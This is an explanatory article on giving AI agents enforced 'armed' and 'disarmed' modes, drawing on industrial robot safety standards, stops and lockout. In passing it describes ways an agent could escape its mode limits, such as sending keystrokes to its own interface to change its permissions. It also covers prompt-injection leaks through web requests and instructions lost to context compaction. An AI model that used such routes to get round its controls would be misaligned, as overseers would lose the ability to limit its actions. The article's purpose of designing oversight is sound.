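# Armed and disarmed modes for AI agents that can pay, delete or move machines

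## What does it mean for an AI agent to be armed or disarmed?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can choose actions and carry them out through other programs as well as write text. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and maintain databases, and some can also spend money, delete data or move machines. One way to control such an agent is to give it two explicit modes. A disarmed agent can look things up and propose actions, but its high-stakes or irreversible actions cannot take effect. An armed agent can carry out those actions within limits set beforehand.

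The terms "armed" and "disarmed" come from weapons and alarm systems. They fit agents imperfectly, because a disarmed burglar alarm does nothing when a door opens, while a disarmed agent keeps reading, searching and drafting. Companies that sell agents use other terms, with somewhat different meanings. Anthropic uses "permission modes" for its coding agent Claude Code, and Microsoft uses "run modes". A permission mode determines which actions run without asking the user first, but not whether an action can take effect at all.

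### How an agent acts

A model only takes in text and puts out text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. The harness is the ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly and handles its output. Practitioners often write "agent = model + harness", though Hugging Face acknowledges that many of these terms have no settled definition.

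The model acts by making tool calls, in a sequence that Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes. A developer gives the model a description of each available tool and its inputs. The model then produces a structured request that names a tool and fills in the inputs, for example a delete tool and a customer number. The harness runs the operation and sends the result back to the model, and this repeats until the model stops calling tools.

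So a model that has requested the deletion of record 4471 has not yet deleted anything. A mode controls what happens between the request and the operation. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers and usually reports it to the customer's program afterwards. There is still an interval between the request and the operation, but the customer does not control what happens in it.

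Whether an agent is disarmed depends on both the model and the harness around it. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* argues that testing a model alone is not enough to assess a deployed agent, because the harness contains the tools, permissions and approvals. A model that is harmless in one harness can be able to empty a bank account in another.

Most tools that use an outside service also need a credential, meaning a key, token or login that the service accepts. In *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards institute NIST, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point out that an ordinary API key (a password for programs) works for anyone who holds it and usually gives access to everything the service offers. Many people let an agent run under their own user account, which gives it all their rights. No mode can permit more than the agent's credentials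 allow. An agent whose key doesn't allow deletion can't delete anything, even if there is confusion about which mode it is in, but if the key allows everything, safety depends on the harness.

A model's context window holds everything it can refer to at a given moment, including the user's instructions and earlier tool results. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. When a session grows too long, the harness or the provider summarises the older parts, which is called context compaction. An instruction such as "don't deploy until I've looked" is text in the window, and Anthropic acknowledges that compaction can remove it. The second model that reviews Claude Code's actions then no longer has that limit to go by. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic tells users to write a rule into the settings instead.

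### Which actions count as consequential

A consequential action is one that is difficult or impossible to undo. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, lists permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments as irreversible actions for which organisations should require human approval. The list is a sensible start, but it is coarse because some payments can be reversed and some deleted files can be recovered.

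Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a finer scale with five classes.

| Class | What undoing the action takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing: no outside state changes | Act without asking |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state that the agent controls | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
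| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask for each action |
| R4, irreversible | No remedy exists | Never act autonomously |

On their account, an agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if a full record of that state exists, the agent can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Deletion can rate almost anywhere on this scale. Deleting a private file is R1 with a complete backup and the right to restore it, and R4 with no backup. Restoring even a good backup can erase later work. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit test files, had a second writer change them afterwards, and then rolled back the entire files. The rollback erased the second writer's work in all eight cases. Merging the versions preserved that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same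 line, the merge procedure left the file unchanged.

A payment usually fails both the second and third requirements, because the money has reached someone else, and the recipient or a bank has to send it back. A refund is compensation, and it may leave fees, shipped goods or a signed contract behind. Waghmare and Sufi caution that the existence of a refund command does not prove that the remaining consequences are bounded.

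A backup can't undo the effects of a machine's movement. A robot arm can return to its starting position, but anything it knocked over stays on the floor. Waghmare and Sufi put changes of physical state in R3, and a serious injury would belong in R4.

When a product offers to rewind a session, it is easy to forget that some of the agent's actions can't be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world. Cutting text from the context window always rolls back the knowledge, but the changes can be only partly reversed. After a rewind, the conversation may contain no trace of a deletion even though the records are still gone.

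Sorting actions into classes takes judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested, the final ratings matched the project's own draft labels for only 75 tools and were stricter for 67. Treating every read as safe and every write as dangerous is also unreliable, because a web request can send private data to an outside server. In a replay of 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 29 runs contained a successful attack that could be tied to a particular action. Pausing before every write would have caught 18 of them. A guard that also paused before web requests, once the agent had read data, caught all 29 and added nine pauses across 1,209 ordinary runs. The whole gain came from the rule about web requests, so the result is little evidence about other kinds of leak, but it does show that a disarmed mode needs to be defined by the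 effects of actions.

### The two states as a machine

An agent's mode, *m*, is either *disarmed* or *armed*, and P(*m*) is the set of actions that the mode permits. P(*disarmed*) contains looking and proposing. P(*armed*) also contains certain consequential actions, within limits set when the agent is armed. These limits specify the kind of action, its target, the maximum amount and when the permission expires.

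1. A tool call *a* runs only if *a* belongs to P(*m*).
2. *m* changes only through events that the agent cannot produce itself.

Arming an agent might require a physical key or a button on a page the agent can't access. The person who armed the agent can disarm it, or it can be disarmed automatically when a timer expires or a budget runs out. The agent starts disarmed and returns to that mode whenever the harness can't determine which mode applies. Transitions usually also have a guard, a condition that must hold before an event can trigger the transition. For example, the state machine in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) admits an action only if the plan covers it, it passes the action gates and the necessary authority exists.

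The second rule is harder to keep. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent whose first version gave the model tools to enter and leave a read-only planning mode. The agent sometimes failed to leave, and a person had to switch it out of the mode by hand. That failure is the safer kind, but a model that can fail to leave a mode can also leave it too early. In the later version, commands the user types, including the one that switches modes, go to the harness without passing through the model. The developers also moved planning to a separate agent that has no write tools. The main agent keeps full access, so only the planner is disarmed.

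An agent that controls a terminal could also produce the event indirectly, by sending keystrokes to its own interface as if the user were typing. Anthropic has Claude Code's reviewer model block this by default because the agent would be changing its own permissions.

A smaller state machine runs inside the larger one, once for every tool call. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a control layer between agents and their tools that evaluates each proposed action and permits, defers or denies it. A deferred action waits for a signal such as a person's approval. Approval sends the action back for evaluation under the policy and state that hold by then, rather than releasing it directly. If the evaluation yields no valid decision record, the action is denied. The ordinary approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse one pending action, amounts to arming the agent for that action only.

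### An example: clearing out old customer records

Suppose a furniture retailer tells its agent to clear out old customer records. The agent starts disarmed, with a credential that can only read the customer database. It finds 4,112 customers with no order in seven years and returns the list, along with the rule it used to select them and the name of the database. If the model calls the delete tool at this stage, the harness blocks the call and reports this to the model.

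An employee reviews the list and removes 40 customers whose furniture is still under warranty. She then arms the agent from a page it cannot open. The grant lasts twenty minutes and only allows the agent to delete the remaining 4,072 records from that database. The harness switches to a credential that permits deletion, checks each call against the list, and disarms the agent when the last record is deleted or the time runs out.

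The records are named, rather than described as "customers with no order in seven years", because another customer may fit that description by the time the employee is back from lunch. A deletion by description would then remove a record that nobody has reviewed. A customer on the list may also have bought a sofa in the meantime, so a careful harness checks both the list and the rule at the moment of deletion. This is the reason for re-evaluating an action after approval, as *Faramesh* does.

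### Four questions to put to any such system

- **What is the mode?** There should be one answer at any moment, and it should settle which actions can take effect. This is less common than it sounds. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, on the company's coding agent Codex, describes two separate settings: a sandbox, which limits the files and networks that the agent's commands can reach, and an approval policy, which decides when the agent must stop and ask. A user has to know both to know what Codex can do.
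- **Who can change it?** The answer should be a list of people and events, and nothing the agent can produce should be on it.
- **What enforces it?** In an advisory mode, the harness merely tells the model what it may not do. In an enforced mode, something outside the model prevents it. The retailer's read-only credential is an interlock, a mechanism that makes an action impossible unless a set condition holds. IMDA recommends system-level controls of this sort where possible, since an agent may bypass or "forget" limits that exist only in its prompt.
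- **How can anyone see it?** Claude Code shows its mode in a status bar, which serves the person at that screen. A colleague who shares the database sees nothing, and neither does someone walking past a robot.

### Three ways to go wrong

A mode error is an action based on a false belief about which mode the system is in. Suppose the retailer's grant had no time limit and the agent was still armed on Monday. A colleague types "clear out the duplicates too", expecting a list to review, and the agent deletes them. The harness worked as its makers intended, but the colleague was wrong about the mode. The opposite mistake can also happen, as when an accountant believes a disarmed agent is armed and a week of invoices goes unpaid. Clearer signals help, and so does a mode that expires automatically.

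In other cases, the person reads the display correctly but the software does not enforce the mode. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent is instructed to research and propose changes without editing. Yet in terminal sessions where the user has made the option to bypass permissions available, an attempted edit runs without a prompt, according to Anthropic. Because the status bar is already accurate, fixing this requires enforcing the mode rather than making the display clearer.

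An armed agent can also act on the wrong target. For example, it could delete 4,072 records from production, the live system that customers use, because everyone involved mistook it for a test copy. This can happen even when everyone knows that the agent is armed and the harness enforces every limit. A better signal or a stronger lock on the mode would not prevent it, and an approval prompt might not either if the database had a misleading name. Grants that identify their target unambiguously help, as do separate credentials for the test copy and the live system. If the agent has credentials only for the test copy, its attempt to delete production records fails with an error message.

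## How do industrial robots switch between safe and dangerous modes?

Factories have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A robot arm that welds or stacks boxes has to move fast and with force, but people sometimes have to come within its reach to adjust it. The main international safety standard for these machines, ISO 10218, addresses this with explicit modes, interlocks that control switching between them, and stops that work whatever the robot's program is doing.

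The standard has two parts. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, covers the robot itself, which counts as an incomplete machine because it still needs a tool and a job. Part 2, which ISO (2025) published alongside it, covers the finished robot cell, which includes the robot, its tool, its workpieces and the safeguards around it. The current edition of Part 1, published in February 2025, replaced the 2011 edition, and its foreword lists mode requirements among the main changes.

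The new edition also requires more safety functions, which are protections built into the control system, such as a stop or a speed limit. Nelson Shea, who chaired the expert group behind the revision, writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that there are now more than 20, up from just a few in 2011, and that much of the new text spells out what careful readers of the old edition could already infer. Even so, every robot manufacturer has gaps to close.

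### Opening the gate

For example, a robot might weld steel chair frames in a fenced cell with one gate. (Some cells have no fence and instead limit the robot's force or speed, or keep it a minimum distance from people.) The robot is in automatic mode, running its program at full speed with nobody inside, which corresponds to an armed agent. A technician notices that one weld is landing a few millimetres off and opens the gate.

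When someone opens the gate, a switch triggers a protective stop, which ends the hazardous movement whatever the program was about to do next. The technician doesn't have to remember to disarm the robot, because she has to open the gate to enter, and that stops it. The Robot Report lists light curtains and laser scanners as other ways to detect a person entering.

A heavy arm needs time to stop. The standard prescribes how to measure the stopping time and distance, and the cell's designer needs those figures to place a fence or light curtain far enough away. Agents have a similar problem, since a deletion that has already reached the database may finish after the harness disarms the agent.

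### Selecting manual mode

The robot can't run automatically with the gate open, but the technician needs it to move so that she can correct the weld. She switches it to manual mode. Robots must have at least two modes, manual for programming and automatic for running the program, according to *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots* by KAN, a German commission that works on occupational safety standards. KAN is describing the final draft of the standard's new edition.

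The traditional mode selector is a key switch. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* describes a selector that can be locked in each position, for instance by removing the key. Each position is clearly identifiable and allows exactly one mode. If a technician takes the key into the cell, a colleague outside can't switch the robot back to automatic. Access codes can replace the key.

Parts of ANSI's summary seem to come from the 2011 edition. For example, it lists microrobots and remotely operated manipulators among the excluded machines, but neither appears in the 2025 list of exclusions. The rule about the selector is probably still in the 2025 edition, because CEN's *Robotics* (2025), the European edition, matches the clause on modes to the EU's legal requirement on mode selection, which calls for a lockable selector with one mode per position. Codex has two separate settings instead of a single switch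 like this.

The draft also separated selecting a mode from activating it. Only activation counts as a safety function, so only activation has to meet the reliability requirements. Tapping the wrong entry on a screen should not by itself create a hazard. KAN points out that manufacturers can therefore avoid adding complex protections to the programming device. A developer could do the same for an agent by putting the menu of modes in the ordinary chat window and the arming step on a page that the agent can't open.

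The technician now picks up the teach pendant, a hand-held control for programming and moving the robot. Only one control station, local or remote, may be active at a time, a rule the standard calls single point of control. While the pendant is active, nobody can start the robot from the main panel or from an office in another city. An agent that accepts instructions from a chat window, a scheduled job and a colleague's account at the same time lacks this protection, and the person who has just disarmed it may not know who else can arm it.

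### Teaching at reduced speed

The technician stands next to the arm and moves it to the correct position for the weld. The robot may move no faster than 250 millimetres per second, the reduced-speed limit given in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. If she takes half a second to react to a wrong movement, the tool travels at most 12.5 centimetres in that time. That is enough to hurt her if she is very close, but it usually leaves her a chance to step back.

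KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two safety specialists at a company that sells robot controls, reports that the draft standard requires safe speed monitoring in this mode for all but the weakest robots. A safety function checks the arm's actual speed rather than relying on the speed set in the program, which could be wrong.

Some faults only appear at working speed, so the 2011 edition allowed a manual high-speed mode. The robot entered that mode at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and the person raised the speed from there. KAN reports that the new edition no longer permits manual high-speed operation with some protective devices switched off. Manufacturers had offered this so that people could watch the process up close. ANSI still lists manual high speed among the new edition's modes. Both accounts could be right if the mode remains available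 with every protective device working, but ANSI's list may be out of date.

Throughout the work, the technician holds down an enabling device, a button on the pendant with three positions:

- When she isn't pressing it, the robot can't move.
- When she presses it halfway, the robot can move, even though the gate is open.
- When she squeezes it all the way in, the robot stops again.

The third position exists because frightened people react in different ways. Someone who sees the arm swinging towards them may drop the pendant or clench both hands around it. An electric shock can also clamp the fingers shut. With a two-position button, a clenched hand would keep the robot moving. When the hand relaxes, the button passes back through the halfway position, so the switch has to ignore that position until the user has let go completely.

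To move the robot, the technician has to hold the enabling device's button halfway down and also give a movement command, for example with a direction key. Holding the button only permits movement, and the permission lasts only as long as she keeps it in that position. With an approval prompt for an agent, the action usually goes ahead once the user has clicked "allow", even if the user has left the room.

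According to KAN, every portable control that can start a movement or cause another hazard needs an enabling device and an emergency stop, whether it is a phone, a tablet or a purpose-built pendant. A tablet that only displays quality-control data needs neither. The requirement depends on what the device can do to the robot, and the same test is a sensible way to decide which of an agent's interfaces need protection.

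### Leaving, resetting and restarting

The technician corrects the weld, walks out, closes the gate and turns the selector back to automatic. The robot must still not move, because someone could be inside even though the gate is closed. A colleague may have followed her in and be kneeling behind the welding table.

A restart interlock therefore keeps the robot stopped until someone resets the safeguard. ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety-related controls to which ISO 10218 refers, sets conditions for a manual reset:

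- A person performs it deliberately, on a separate device.
- It works only if all the safety functions and safeguards are operating.
- It causes no movement itself. It only allows the control system to accept a separate start command.
- It takes effect when the person releases the button, so a button that is jammed or taped down doesn't count.

The reset button belongs outside the cell, where the person pressing it can see that nobody is inside. After the reset, the technician presses start, and the robot begins to weld again. Two actions are slower than one, but they separate confirming that the cell is safe to run from telling the robot to run.

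Software often combines resetting and restarting in one step. Suppose an agent loses its connection halfway through a bulk deletion and resumes as soon as the network returns, before anyone has checked that the remaining records are still the right ones to delete. A harness that followed the robot rule would keep the agent disarmed after any interruption, ask a person to check the situation, and wait for a separate instruction to continue.

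ISO 10218-1 also has a clause on status indication and warning devices, and refers to another standard for the colours of indicator lights. A lamp on the robot is visible to people who can't see the pendant or the selector, which is an advantage over the status bar of a coding agent. But the lamp can't replace the interlocks, because someone facing the other way won't see it.

### Emergency, protective and normal stops

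The gate automatically triggered a protective stop. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a red button after noticing danger. The new edition adds a normal stop for occasions such as the end of a shift. IBF Solutions explains that a normal stop must also be safe; for instance, the robot must not drop what it is holding. Having a normal stop should also discourage workers from using the emergency stop as an off switch.

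Agents also need a normal stop that is separate from the emergency stop. If the only way to halt an agent is to kill its process, a user who stops it at the end of the day may leave a database half changed. That user may then hesitate to kill the process when something is wrong.

### How reliable do these functions have to be?

A protective stop that fails silently may be worse than none, because people walk into the cell trusting it. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from *a*, the lowest, to *e*. The level depends largely on the probability per hour of a dangerous failure, meaning one that leaves the function unable to act when someone needs it. IBF Solutions lists these default levels from Part 2:

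| Safety function | What it has to do | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | End all hazardous machine functions | PL *c* |
| Protective stop | End the hazardous functions that the protective device is there to control | PL *d* |
| Enabling function | Trigger a protective stop | PL *d* |
| Reduced speed | Keep the robot at or below its set limit, at most 250 mm/s | PL *d* |

PL *d* permits less than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years of continuous running), and PL *c* permits less than three. A plant with 1,000 robots running day and night could see almost nine such failures a year in its protective stops if they only just met the PL *d* limit. Most of these would hurt nobody, because an injury also requires that a person depends on the stop before anyone has noticed the fault.

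The emergency stop has the lower requirement, perhaps because workers rely on the protective stop every time they open the gate, whereas the emergency stop is a backup for when something else has already gone wrong.

The designer of a cell can depart from the default levels, but only on the basis of a more extensive risk assessment, which also means more paperwork. Manufacturers of the robot itself must use the levels in the annex to Part 1, according to KAN.

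The 2011 edition also required most safety functions to meet PL *d* and use an architecture called category 3, in which a single fault does not disable the function. This usually means two independent channels. KEBA's specialists report that the draft also accepts a different architecture if the probability of a dangerous failure is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one failure in 258 years. They wonder whether this will lead to robots with only one safety channel. The change would allow a calculated probability to take the place of the required architecture, and the accuracy of that calculation depends on the failure data used.

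None of these levels apply to the welding program, and the gate will still stop the robot however many mistakes the program contains. This matters for AI agents because nobody can calculate a comparable failure rate for a language model. Designers could follow the robot standard's approach by leaving the model ungraded and requiring that the smaller, simpler mechanism that can stop it be reliable.

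The standard sets lighter requirements for weak robots. In the draft that KAN describes, a Class I robot has moving parts weighing at most 10 kilograms in total, exerts a force of at most 50 newtons (roughly the weight of a five-kilogram object) and moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second. Everything else is Class II. Class I robots usually need only PL *b*, according to IBF Solutions. Most industrial robots are Class II, according to IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026). The class depends on how much harm the machine can physically do, not on how well its program works. By the same logic, an agent whose credentials limit it to ten-dollar refunds would need lighter controls than one that can empty the account.

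### What the standard does not cover

ISO 10218 applies to workplaces that are closed to the public, where the people near the robot are working adults. It excludes military, police, medical, underwater and space robots, as well as consumer products, service robots that the public can approach, and machines that lift or carry people. It covers an arm mounted on a moving base, but not the hazards of the base driving around. It also covers misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, so a worker's mistake does not always excuse the manufacturer.

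Robots built before the new edition came out are also exempt. KEBA put the number of industrial robots in use at almost 3.5 million in early 2024, so many of them follow older rules. KAN adds that the final drafts did not cover self-developing AI in safety functions, although new EU machinery rules do. The standard is a good model for controlling an unreliable program from outside, but it offers little guidance on using a learning system as the safeguard.

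### Lockout removes the energy

All the protections described so far leave the robot connected to its power supply. US law generally requires more for repairs and maintenance. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lockout/tagout rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, applies when a machine could start unexpectedly or release stored energy during such work.

Suppose the welding robot needs a new motor. The technician shuts the robot down, opens the switch that disconnects it from the electricity supply, and puts her own padlock on the switch. She then releases or restrains any remaining energy, for example by venting compressed air or supporting an arm that could fall, and checks that the robot has no power, typically by trying to start it. If three people are working on the robot, each attaches a separate lock, and the power stays off until all three locks are removed. As a rule, only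 the person who attached a lock may remove it.

Under OSHA's rule, push buttons and selector switches do not count as devices for isolating energy. They only send a signal to the control system, which could fail or receive a different signal, so turning the selector to manual does not replace lockout. According to KAN, ISO 10218 supports lockout on the manufacturer's side by requiring that users be able to lock or secure a robot in its de-energised position.

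Tagout, the weaker alternative to lockout, uses a tag on the switch that warns people not to turn it on but doesn't physically stop them. OSHA allows a tag alone if the switch can't be locked, or if the employer can show that the tag protects workers as well as a lock would. The difference between a tag and a lock resembles the one between an advisory mode and an enforced mode in an agent.

Lockout can't replace manual mode, because nobody can teach a robot that has no power. The lockout rule also exempts minor adjustments during normal production if they are routine, repetitive and integral to production, and if other measures protect the worker effectively. Factories therefore need reduced speed and the enabling device to protect people during work that requires the robot to move, and lockout for work that doesn't.

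For an agent, the nearest equivalent to lockout is to revoke its credential during the work. But the personal padlock has no common equivalent. If an engineer revokes an agent's database key while she repairs a table, a colleague with administrator rights can usually issue a new one without asking her.

### What accidents show

Deaths from robots are rare. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 in 26 years. In 78% of them, the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power, and many of those deaths happened during maintenance. This fits the standard's focus on the times when a person enters the robot's workspace.

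Serious injuries are more common. Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots, with injuries including finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The true number is higher, because employers only have to file these reports for the most serious injuries, and many states run their own systems. Neither total shows how often someone had bypassed an interlock or a robot restarted unexpectedly, so the evidence on those causes comes mostly from individual cases.

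One of the earliest deaths caused by an industrial robot was that of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Japan, who went to check a faulty robot in 1981. According to press accounts from the time, opening the fence would have cut the robot's power, but Urada climbed over it. He then accidentally touched a switch that started the robot, and the arm pushed him against another machine and killed him. The interlock was working, but it could only detect people who used the gate. With an enabling device, accidentally touching the start switch would not have been enough to move the arm.

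In 2016, a robot fatally crushed Regina Elsea at Ajin USA, a car-parts factory in Alabama. The production line had stopped, and she and several colleagues had entered the robot's cell to clear a sensor fault when the robot abruptly restarted. A robot waiting for a sensor signal looks much the same as one that is switched off. Nobody had locked out the power, which would have meant padlocking the disconnect switch and would have kept the robot still even after the fault cleared. In 2020 the company pleaded guilty to wilfully violating the lockout rule.

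## How do collaborative robots and humanoids stay safe without a fence?

The gate on the welding cell works because people rarely need to go inside. At an assembly bench where a robot arm holds a gearbox while a worker bolts on the cover, the worker is within the arm's reach all day. A switch that stopped the robot whenever a person came near would keep it stopped for most of the shift. ISO uses the term "collaborative task" for any part of the robot's work done while a person is in the same safeguarded space.

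Four methods replace the switch: monitored standstill, hand-guided control, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 set them out in 2016 under slightly different names, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated most of its content. Nelson Shea expects the specification to become a separate standard later.

In a monitored standstill, the robot stops while a person is in its space. Its motors can stay powered, but a safety function checks that it doesn't move. The robot can resume by itself once the person has left, without the manual reset that a fenced cell needs, as long as sensors would detect a person anywhere in the space.

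Under hand-guided control, the worker steers the arm by a handle near its tool, typically while holding an enabling device like the one on a teach pendant. For example, the robot can lift a car seat while the worker guides it into place.

### Keeping a measured distance

Speed and separation monitoring allows the robot to move near people but not to touch them. The robot has to stop before a person can reach it, so the control system needs to know how much distance that takes. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066 for the protective separation distance:

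S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

*Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) uses a speed of 0.5 metres per second and a stopping time of 0.4 seconds for a small robot arm called the UR3. For this example, we also assume a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, even braking, and the values below for the last three terms.

| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
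| S_h | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 m/s × 0.5 s = 0.80 m |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.5 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.05 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | ½ × 0.5 m/s × 0.4 s = 0.10 m |
| C | How far a hand can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | 0.10 m |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | 0.05 m |
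| Z_r | Error in the robot's measured position | 0.001 m |

The total is about 1.1 metres. *Vision-Based Safety System* gives roughly 0.8 metres, using its own values for the remaining terms. The walking speed of 1.6 metres per second is a standard assumption for systems that don't measure the person's actual speed.

Most of the 1.1 metres comes from the person's movement, and the robot accounts for only 15 centimetres. Slowing the robot still shortens the distance considerably, because a slower robot stops sooner and the person has less time to walk. At a quarter of the speed, with the same braking, the distance falls to about 0.5 metres. A robot can therefore slow down as someone approaches and stop only if they keep coming. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) applies the rule this way, using the current distance to limit how fast the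 robot and the person may approach each other.

The formula's result is only as accurate as the stopping figures used in it. For a larger arm, the UR10e, *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of 0.236 metres before any allowance for the sensors, using a top speed of 5 metres per second and a stop within 0.1 seconds and 5 centimetres. An arm braking evenly from that speed would travel 25 centimetres in 0.1 seconds, so the figures are consistent only if the arm is limited to about 1 metre per second. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes separate safety functions that limit stopping time and stopping distance, which can keep the robot within the values the designer assumed.

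Better sensing also lets robots work closer to people. Industrial sites usually put a light curtain around the workspace, which stops the robot when anyone crosses it. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), a robot can keep working while someone is about 20 centimetres away if its system continuously measures the person's pose and calculates everywhere the person and the robot could reach.

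### Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting allows a robot to touch a person but caps how hard the contact can be. An annex to ISO/TS 15066 lists the maximum force and pressure for different parts of the body. The pressure limits come largely from experiments in which volunteers reported when increasing pressure began to hurt, so they mark the onset of pain rather than injury. The limits are stricter for a hand the robot pins against a table than for one it knocks aside, because the pinned hand can't move away.

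A designer then has to convert a force limit into a speed limit. A simple model treats the body part as a spring that absorbs the energy of the collision:

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

F_max is the permitted force and k is the stiffness of the body part. The effective mass μ combines the masses of the body part and the moving robot, with 1/μ = 1/m_body + 1/m_robot. Suppose the robot's moving mass is 10 kilograms, the force limit is 200 newtons and the stiffness is 50,000 newtons per metre. (These are round numbers for illustration, not the limits in the specification.) The maximum speed is then about 1.2 metres per second for a hand of 0.6 kilograms, but only about 0.3 metres per second for a chest with an effective mass of 40 kilograms, because a light hand gives way when the robot hits it and a torso hardly moves. A real chest is softer than a hand, which narrows the gap between the two speeds.

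The robot often can't detect which part of the body it might hit. Designers therefore usually set one constant speed based on the worst possible collision at that workplace, which slows production, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*. The paper proposes using neural networks to locate people and raising the speed when they are far enough away. This would save time, but safety would then depend partly on a learned model, and an error in locating someone's head could lead to a dangerous speed.

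### Why no robot is collaborative on its own

Manufacturers have long sold light, force-limited arms as "collaborative robots", or cobots. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 doesn't use the term because, according to ISO, only an application can be validated as collaborative. An application includes the robot, its tool, the workpiece and the task program.

The object a robot arm carries can affect whether contact stays within the pressure limits, even if the program and force limit don't change. A force of 100 newtons spread over ten square centimetres of padding produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre. If the same arm carries sheet metal and the edge touches half a square centimetre of skin, the same force produces 200 newtons per square centimetre. IDEC notes that Part 2 of the standard now has a clause on assessing contact between operators and any moving part of the application.

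Likewise, how much damage an AI agent can do depends on its harness as well as its model.

### Staying armed within limits

With the last two methods, the machine stays armed while people are around it. The safety function measures distance, speed or force and intervenes when a limit is reached, whatever the program is doing. A $20 cap on each refund an agent issues would work similarly if something outside the model enforced it.

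The comparison is imperfect because gentle bumps don't usually add up to an injury, whereas 10,000 refunds of $20 cost $200,000. An agent therefore needs a limit on the total as well as on each action. Some actions are also harmful in any amount. If customer records have no backup, an agent limited to one deletion a day can still permanently destroy one record a day.

### Robots that fall over when the power goes off

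Cutting the power to a fixed arm usually makes it safe, because its brakes hold it in place. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so without power it falls, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the fail-passive gap. The safe state for such a robot is standing still under active control, which requires its motors, sensors and balancing software to keep working.

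The Siemens team built a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres in which a Unitree G1 humanoid moved a small cube between two stations. A light curtain guarded the open side. When something crossed it, a safety controller sent a wireless stop command, and the robot's walking software had to bring it to a balanced halt.

Everything up to sending that command can be certified with established methods. In the conventional Siemens emergency stop that the team used for comparison, the last link is a pair of switches that cut the power, with a calculated dangerous failure rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. In the humanoid, the last link is the balancing software, and nobody has established a failure rate for it.

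The robot also takes time to stop. The electronics need only a fraction of a second, but the robot takes between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to come to a halt. Ding and colleagues put the worst case for the whole chain at about 1.1 seconds, based on the wireless delay they measured. The total is nearer 1.3 seconds with the longest delay the system tolerates before it stops the robot anyway. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 2 metres in 1.3 seconds, which is more than the width of the cell, and the robot may be walking towards them.

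Braking harder doesn't necessarily help, because an abrupt halt can knock the robot off balance. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step first. When the team cut communications in four ways, three times each, the robot came to a stable standstill every time. However, twelve successes are still compatible with a failure rate of one in five, and the industrial standards express reliability in failures per million hours. The team left wider reliability tests to a later study.

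Agility Robotics, an American company whose humanoid Digit moves bins in warehouses, uses a similar kind of stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, when someone presses the emergency stop, the motors stay powered until the robot has halted without falling, and then the power goes off. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) adds that Digit has a separate safety controller rated at performance level *d*. That rating is for the controller, so it doesn't by itself establish how reliably the legs will carry out the stop.

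Earlier versions of Agility's Digit humanoid had to work behind barriers. The Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work without them. It stops or sits down when someone gets too close, and it gives visual and audible signals before it moves, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Sitting makes sense because it leaves the robot a much shorter fall if its power or software fails. Claims Journal still rates legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels. The Digit 5 ships in 2027, so customers can't yet test Agility's claims in daily use.

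Some software agents have the same problem. Disarming an agent that controls a greenhouse's heating could kill the plants on a freezing night. A plain thermostat that takes over when the agent stops would provide a safe state that doesn't depend on the model.

### The standard is still a draft

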